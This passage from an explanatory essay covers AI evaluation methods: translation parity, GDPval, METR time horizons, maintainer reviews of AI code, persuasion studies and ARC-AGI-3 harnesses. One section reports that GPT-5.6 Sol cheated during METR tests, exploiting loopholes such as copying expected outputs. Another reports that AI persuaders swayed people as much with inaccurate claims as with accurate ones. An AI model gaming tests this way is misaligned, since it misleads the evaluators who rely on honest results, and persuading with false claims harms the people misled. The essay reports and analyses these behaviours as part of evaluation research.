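*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which re-examined Microsoft's claim, sets out two definitions of human parity. Under the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent to a human one. Under the second, it reaches parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores of its translations and those of human translations. Microsoft relied on the second definition, under which a smaller test makes parity easier to reach. Suppose judges really prefer the human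 translation in 55 percent of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a standard significance test would detect this preference only about 17 percent of the time, so the machine would "reach parity" in roughly five tests out of six. With 1,000 comparisons, the test would detect it almost 90 percent of the time.

Critics questioned who the judges were and what they were shown. Microsoft had used bilingual crowd workers, who scored one sentence at a time. *Attaining the Unattainable?* found that professional translators agreed with one another more often than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. It also found that some of the Chinese news used as source text had first been written in English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translators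 still did better than the system.

A judge who sees isolated sentences can't notice that a company changes its name halfway through an article, or that "he" becomes "she". *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) found that the verdict depended on who the judges were and whether they saw the surrounding text. Judges preferred the professional human translations more strongly when they read whole documents. Those translations also contained significantly fewer errors than the machine translations, which suggests that the crowd workers had missed real differences in quality.

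However, stricter judging doesn't always favour people. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) applied similar criticisms to claims from a 2019 translation competition. It rejected the claims for English to Russian and German to English, but not the claim of parity for English to German.

### Professional work, wins and ties

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, applies this kind of comparison to office work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work that experienced professionals had done. A task may ask for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file, and takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

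Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style alone, so graders could still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader with a view about AI could have acted on these clues. Two experts also reached the same judgment only 71 percent of the time, while an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time.

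Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Experts preferred its work or called a tie in 47.6 percent of comparisons, and preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4 percent. The paper's description of the leading models as approaching parity with experts is fair, but it would be wrong to say that Claude won nearly half the comparisons, because some of the 47.6 percent were ties.

Ties matter more as scores rise. In December 2025, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) described a score of 70.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a "win rate", although it included ties. The table shows what the same score would mean with different hypothetical shares of ties.

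| Ties | Model wins outright | Professional wins outright | Model wins or ties | Professional wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.9% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 50.9% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 49.1% |
| 40% | 30.9% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 69.1% |

In the last row, the model and the professional are almost equal, yet each "won or tied" about 70 percent of the time. A fairer summary gives half a point for a tie, so that equal work scores 50 percent. GPT-5.2 would then score 70.9, 60.9 or 50.9 percent. It would still come out ahead in all three cases, but its margin above 50 percent would range from about one point to about 21.

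The best model in OpenAI's later results reached about 74 percent, again including ties. The newest rankings, from Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA, compare models only with one another, so they don't measure how often an expert would prefer a model's work to a professional's. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with 1,866 Elo points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means the leader's work would win about 51 percent of the time.

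Even a high score against professionals on GDPval would apply only to clearly specified tasks that a person can complete alone at a computer. Its instructions contain all the context the model needs, whereas people at work often have to find out what a client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context, the models did worse.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

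Automatic tests are much cheaper than expert judges and, for software, seem objective. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, checked whether code that passes them is good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers of three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

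The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. To measure this strictness, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34 percent would therefore score 50 percent. The models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

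The same reviewers also rejected almost a third of the human-written changes, even though that code had been good enough for their own projects. Without this comparison, a reader might attribute every rejection of the AI's code to poor work by the AI.

Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, while others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the problem at all. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the code, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of doing better. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR removed leftover debugging files from the AI changes and asked the maintainers not to demand new tests, both of which helped the models.

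METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests. It checked 27 problems and found one where a valid solution had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests among the problems that models often failed. If METR's sample has more faulty tests than its small check suggests, maintainers would have accepted somewhat more AI work than the study reports. The models are also old (the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5), so the size of the gap may have changed.

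### Research papers in front of the people who asked the question

A research paper is harder to judge than a code change, since its value depends on whether the question, method and conclusion are good. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers which ones AI had written. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop in 2025, and a leading conference accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, into its main programme.

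Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that such acceptances are weak evidence. When the AI conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

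Kirgis and colleagues found two research teams whose papers were not yet public. They gave each team's central question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer because the teams' findings weren't online, and the judges had already spent months on the same question.

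Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, and both reviewers were confident in their grades. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as findings. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, almost all the same problems appeared.

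The authors are expert judges but not neutral ones. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. METR's maintainers also reviewed human code that had already been accepted, and they rejected almost a third of it. Kirgis and colleagues had no similar check, such as a paper on the same question by a graduate student with six days to write it, which the authors might also have rejected.

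Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and those reviews raised many of the same problems as the human ones. Both papers also broke the conferences' rules on length. The study gives good reason to think these two attempts fell well below the standard of a top conference, but two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

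### Who appoints the graders

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for school students, two companies claimed gold-medal scores for their AI systems. Google DeepMind had the Olympiad's coordinators grade its system's proofs. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its model's proofs, which it also published. Each system solved five of the six problems and received 35 points out of 42.

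The cut-off for a gold medal that year was exactly 35, so losing one point would have turned either result into silver. The official marking guidelines are not public, and a researcher at Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using them. The objection is reasonable for the medal, because graders without the guidelines could easily differ from the coordinators by one point. It matters much less for the claim that OpenAI's model can solve Olympiad problems, because any mathematician can check the published proofs, and a proof that loses one point for a small gap is still impressive.

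Official grading also makes it harder for a company to hide a poor result, provided that the company registers with the organisers beforehand and they publish every result. A company that arranges its own grading can wait for the marks and say nothing if they are poor.

### Measuring the effect on an audience

Researchers can measure persuasion by whether the audience changed its mind, so nobody has to rate the quality of the work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted by text with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

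The human persuaders included professional fundraisers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours for research and could win up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

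| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI beat every group, so the verdict is the same whichever group serves as the human baseline, but it depends heavily on the conditions under which the AI runs. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and made its messages as short as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

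A campaign that uses AI to text voters won't slow the AI down, so the full-speed result is the relevant one for predicting the campaign's effect. The slowed version is the better test of whether the AI argues more skilfully than people, and in that version the AI only matched them. The experiment also put people at a slight disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, although both restrictions helped keep AI-written text out of their messages.

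The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and the audience could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. An expert grading the same conversations for honesty or quality of argument might therefore have ranked the persuaders quite differently.

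Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The threefold ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a 95 percent range of about 11 to 18 pence.

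The result also depends on when researchers measure it. In September 2026 they contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than those who had talked to the fundraisers.

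## Measuring by how long a task takes a person

Attitude scales, win rates against professionals and exam marks use different units, so their results can't be compared directly. METR rates AI systems by how long tasks take a skilled person, a measure that applies to many kinds of work. A system's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which gives OpenAI's model o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR also found that the best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

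The hours in a two-hour horizon refer to human labour, as a January note by one of the method's main authors explains (METR, 2026). People often take the figure to mean that a system can work alone for two hours, but the system might finish the same task in ten minutes, or run all night and fail.

### From task times to a curve

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score. The original suite combined HCAST and RE-Bench, two sets of software and AI research tasks, with 66 shorter tasks written for it. Tasks in the suite take a person between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

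METR then times people with relevant expertise on the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has completed a task, it uses an estimate. The AI system attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50 percent. The curve uses the logarithm of time because ten extra minutes make a big difference to a five-minute task and almost none to an eight-hour one.

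On the original suite, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.4 doublings. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the slope is

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)}\approx\frac{1.39}{3.42}\approx 0.4 \text{ per doubling}$$

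These two figures determine the whole curve, and the table shows what it implies for other task lengths. Only the rows for 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes are METR's findings. The others are illustrations calculated from the curve.

| Time a person needs | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes (METR) | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
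| 4 hours 49 minutes (METR) | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's success rate falls so gradually as tasks get longer that the horizon is a poor guide to where the model stops being useful. Opus 4.5 "can do five-hour tasks" only in the sense that it succeeds at about half of them, and it succeeds at almost as large a share of eight-hour tasks.

The figure of seven seconds at 99 percent success shouldn't be taken literally. The formula assumes that the success rate changes with task length in the same way all along the curve, and a few faulty short tasks would be enough to distort the estimates at high success rates.

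### Half the time, or nearly always

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, which caused some alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that 50 percent is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He also pointed out that nobody had data at 95 or 99 percent.

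METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent success, which are much shorter than those at 50 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives about four hours for Mythos Preview at 80 percent. Nathan Witkin, in his highly critical article *Against the METR graph*, grants that horizons at 80 percent have grown at a similar rate to those at 50 percent. The choice between the two therefore affects how capable a system looks today much more than how fast systems seem to be improving.

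The appropriate success rate depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can tell in a minute whether a fix works may gain a lot from a system that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. A company that wants to let the system change its payroll software unsupervised would need a much higher rate, and Marcus's objection is right for that use.

Measuring a 99 percent horizon would be difficult, though. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time on tasks of a given length, an evaluator would need about 300 independent attempts with no failures. Eight runs on each of a few dozen similar tasks would provide enough attempts, but they would not be independent, because a system that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

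### Whose time counts

METR's human times come mostly from competent programmers who are new to the particular problem. Naam reports that a specialist in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster on every task, Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon would fall from 4 hours 49 minutes to 29 minutes, with no change in what the model can do.

Both figures could be useful. A firm choosing between the model and a freelancer who has never seen the code should use the newcomer's time. A team that has maintained the code for years should use its own time, and would find the model much less impressive.

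Averaging only the successful attempts also underestimates how long tasks take. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, it counts as a three-hour task, although most of the people who tried it would have needed more than six. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. That would give Opus 4.5 a horizon between six and seven hours.

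People also differ widely in speed. According to the reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes could then be anywhere from about two to eleven hours. Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers, and given this range, he seems right to distrust the exact horizons.

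The doubling time is much less sensitive, and it moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. If METR's people took twice as long as they should have on every task, the horizons of old and new models would all double, and the ratio between them would stay the same. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical programmer, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

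### Thirty-one long tasks

The curve is only as reliable as the tasks near the point where it crosses 50 percent. For the best models of 2025, that point fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems.

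A co-author of METR's paper, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explained why there were so few tasks. The team had wanted a measure that people could interpret, accepted that it would use data inefficiently, and made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and released it as Time Horizon 1.1. Of these tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates. The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, about 11 percent longer than before. The model was the same, so the difference came from the new tasks and the new software METR used to run them.

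Within weeks the larger suite was also too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the number literally. METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February.

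The upper end of the interval is so high because METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only with tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence to rule out a horizon of 30 or even 60 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

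For Mythos Preview, METR reported only the lower bound. In May, it warned in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Marcus calls this worry about a "broken" graph a red herring, because the suite still has plenty of room to measure 80 percent horizons. He has a point, since those horizons fall among shorter tasks, which METR has more of and has timed more often. But that doesn't make the 50 percent horizon any easier to measure.

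### A mistake in the slope

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on older ones (METR, 2026).

The error concerned regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add to keep a fitted curve from following the data too closely. In a logistic curve, this penalty usually flattens the slope. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.40 per doubling of task length, its curve crosses 50 percent at 11 hours. With a slope of 0.44, it crosses at 8.9 hours. The difference in slope would be hard to see on a graph, but it shortens the horizon by about a fifth.

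This may also explain why recent models were more affected. An older model succeeds on some tasks and fails on many others, so its results determine the crossing point whatever the exact slope. A recent model succeeds on most of the suite, so its crossing point lies near the longest tasks, where the slope matters much more.

A 20 percent cut would lower a 12-hour horizon to 9.6 hours, well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that METR had already reported for Opus 4.6. Anyone who treated the published figure as accurate to the hour would have been misled, but the correction is small compared with that uncertainty.

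### GPT-5.6 Sol and the runs in which it cheated

A far larger discrepancy appeared in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. METR detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, for example by finding and copying the expected output instead of writing a program that calculates it.

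The result depends on how METR treats those runs. R&D World gives all three values.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest. By METR's usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. By the most generous rule, Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

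Leaving out the doubtful runs removed much of the evidence from several of the longest tasks, which determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50 percent. The resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the runs in which Sol used a loophole as failures makes sense for a customer, because a program that only appears to work is useless to them. But it probably understates what Sol could do, since Sol might have been able to solve the task without the shortcut. Counting the runs as successes credits Sol with skills it never showed. Finding the loophole may take some skill too, though, and an evaluator worried about a system that evades controls would want to know about it.

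OpenAI required its communications and legal staff to approve METR's account (METR, 2026) before publication because it had shared sensitive information. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. That seems right, so a claim about Sol's horizon is close to meaningless unless it says how cheating was treated.

### Tasks in a suite and tasks at work

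Even an exactly measured horizon would apply only to the kind of task in the suite. Marcus notes that the graph covers software, not general intelligence. METR had acknowledged this limitation in 2025, when it began estimating horizons for other activities, including self-driving and computer use, from data that were often less robust.

Witkin mainly complains that the tasks don't resemble real software work either. A computer must be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgment about what a good solution would be. They require no coordination with other people or AI agents, they rarely require conserving a limited resource, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Witkin took this list from METR's own paper. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they share such features of real work, and Witkin points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30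 percent of the messier half. He thinks METR should have made that its main result.

The 30 percent success rate is good evidence that the headline time horizons overstated the abilities of the models of the time. It can't replace those horizons, because a success rate means little without the length of the tasks, and those models are now well out of date. More recent evidence also suggests overstatement, including METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests.

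Naam compares the horizons with records of how AI performs inside the companies that build it. At 80 percent success, he calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. He would expect horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, from benchmark results.

Part of this gap comes from comparing AI systems with different groups of people. OpenAI's researchers are specialists working on their own projects. If they are ten times faster than the people METR timed, the messiness of real work only has to explain a remaining gap of three or four times. The comparison is also weaker because Naam derives the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not from METR's tests of the same models, and because the human times for OpenAI's tasks are estimates.

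Naam's case that progress on real work is slow looks weaker at other success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures imply a 50 percent horizon of roughly two hours in October, compared with Naam's 16 minutes at 80 percent. A single horizon for "AI research" would also hide differences between kinds of work, since success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

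### Week-long tasks and matters of judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks than the original suite. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

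In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress was near the top of her range. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and METR again appears to have estimated how long many of the new tasks take a person.

For the update, METR also tested models on work that a computer can't easily score. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person can presumably score an argument in much less than a week, so when a task depends on judgment, the time it takes a person is a poor guide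 to how difficult it is for these models.

Astra's horizon is also much shorter when it can't write out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Those tests used different tasks from METR's, so the restriction doesn't account for the whole difference between half an hour and a week. But the half-hour figure is more relevant to how much Astra can work out without leaving a written record.

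## Running the system and scoring the result

Before a test begins, an evaluator sets many conditions, including whether the model may write out its reasoning, what information it keeps from one step to the next, how much the run may cost and how many tries it gets. Someone then has to turn what the model did into a score. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 under twelve sets of conditions, and the scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent.

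### What the model remembers between moves

In ARC-AGI-3, a model receives a grid, picks a move, receives the new grid and picks again, sometimes for hundreds of moves. Each time, it can reason privately before writing a reply that contains the move. The harness determines how much of the earlier grids, reasoning and replies the model still has when it picks the next move.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, every model receives a short prompt, given in *ARC-AGI-3*, that tells it to win the game and explains that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model can therefore leave itself notes, but it loses any private reasoning that it doesn't copy into them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, as of July, the official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each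 grid has 64 × 64 cells, or at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 grids, while one level of a public game takes about 50 moves.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer built for the model. For Astra, the harness keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the harness condenses the earlier part (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of deleting it.

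ARC Prize tried both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The scores are for the semi-private environments, which ARC Prize does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
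| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra's worst score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points higher than its best score with the Standard harness, and every adapter run was cheaper than every Standard run. Effort made a big difference in the Standard harness but hardly any with the adapter, presumably because a model that remembers its conclusions can act on them instead of thinking hard to work out the game again on each move.

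Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off reasons in its reply instead, and the harness keeps the reply. Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize scores a single run instead of averaging several. Its testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost far more, so readers need the published costs to know how much was spent to get a score.

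### Why 99.9 against 7.8 is the wrong comparison

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's score of 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with two changed settings, but it does not give the score Sol would have had with them.

On launch day the programmer Simon Willison reported both of Astra's scores, with the harness and cost for each (Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*), but many news outlets did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own site's launch coverage compared 99.9 with 7.8 without any caveat. Astra scored 62.7 in the Standard harness, which makes the improvement over 7.8 eightfold instead of nearly thirteenfold.

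Nobody has published Sol's score on the hidden environments with the Provider Adapter, but OpenAI's July experiment allows a very rough estimate. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3 percent in the official harness and 38.3 percent, with only a sixth as much output, when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. If those settings had raised its score on the hidden environments by the same proportion, Sol would have scored about 22 percent there instead of 7.8. OpenAI had argued in July that 7.8 percent understated Sol's ability, yet five weeks later it used the same figure to show how far Astra had advanced.

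The July result led to another mismatched comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol's score was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the hidden ones. This mismatch is hard to correct for because ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its technical paper but harder in its testing policy. Sol itself scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones.

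### A common interface or the developer's own

ARC Prize supports the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, so a difference in scores should come from the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only that interface.

OpenAI replies that it trains its models to build on their earlier private reasoning, and that the models keep this reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model in a state that most customers never encounter. According to OpenAI, Sol took a long time over each move in the official harness because it had to interpret the game again each time.

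François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this. He told critics that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He recognised "a potential parity issue" if developers used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

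An identical interface can still favour some models over others. If one company trains its models to think privately and another trains its models to do more of their thinking in their replies, discarding the private part will hurt the first company's models more. The Decoder also asked whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's already had. The Standard harness therefore gives a better comparison than mixing harnesses does, but it doesn't measure a model in isolation.

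The Provider Adapter result is more relevant to a customer deciding whether to buy Astra, since the customer can use the same features. The adapter also seems closer to the conditions for the people in ARC Prize's study, who could remember their thinking from one move to the next. But Astra could write notes, and those people had no scratch pad.

### Harnesses that supply part of the solution

Giving a model a strategy is very different from retaining its own reasoning. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

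ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids and use the controls well enough, since otherwise no harness could have raised its score to 97.1 percent. It also concluded that results from specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because they don't carry over reliably to new games. The harness did help with one unfamiliar game, since neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. But the average of the two scores, 48.5 percent, is far from both and would be no use for predicting the model's score on a third game.

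A harness that lets the model write and run programs can make an even larger difference. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, gave models a workspace with files, a command line and Python. In the most elaborate version, the model had to write a program that simulated the game, simplify it, and check its predictions against every move recorded so far. Together, Rodionov's and OpenAI's results give three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games.

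| How GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| With a coding workspace, simulation and checking | About 99% |

The last score is limited evidence of how Sol would do on new games. Sol came out after the public games did, so its training data might have included material about them, and Rodionov didn't test any hidden games. ARC Prize's human players also couldn't run code. ARC Prize tested Astra in a similar workspace and described the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

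Rodionov's main experiment also shows that scores depend on the model as well as the harness. It compared four versions of the workspace using two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and a better model or more reasoning effort often raised the score more than a better workspace did. At maximum effort, Sol finished every level even with the version that only required a written description of the game. A harness can compensate for something a model lacks, so better models may need less help. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to completing every level.

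### Scores that changed after the launch

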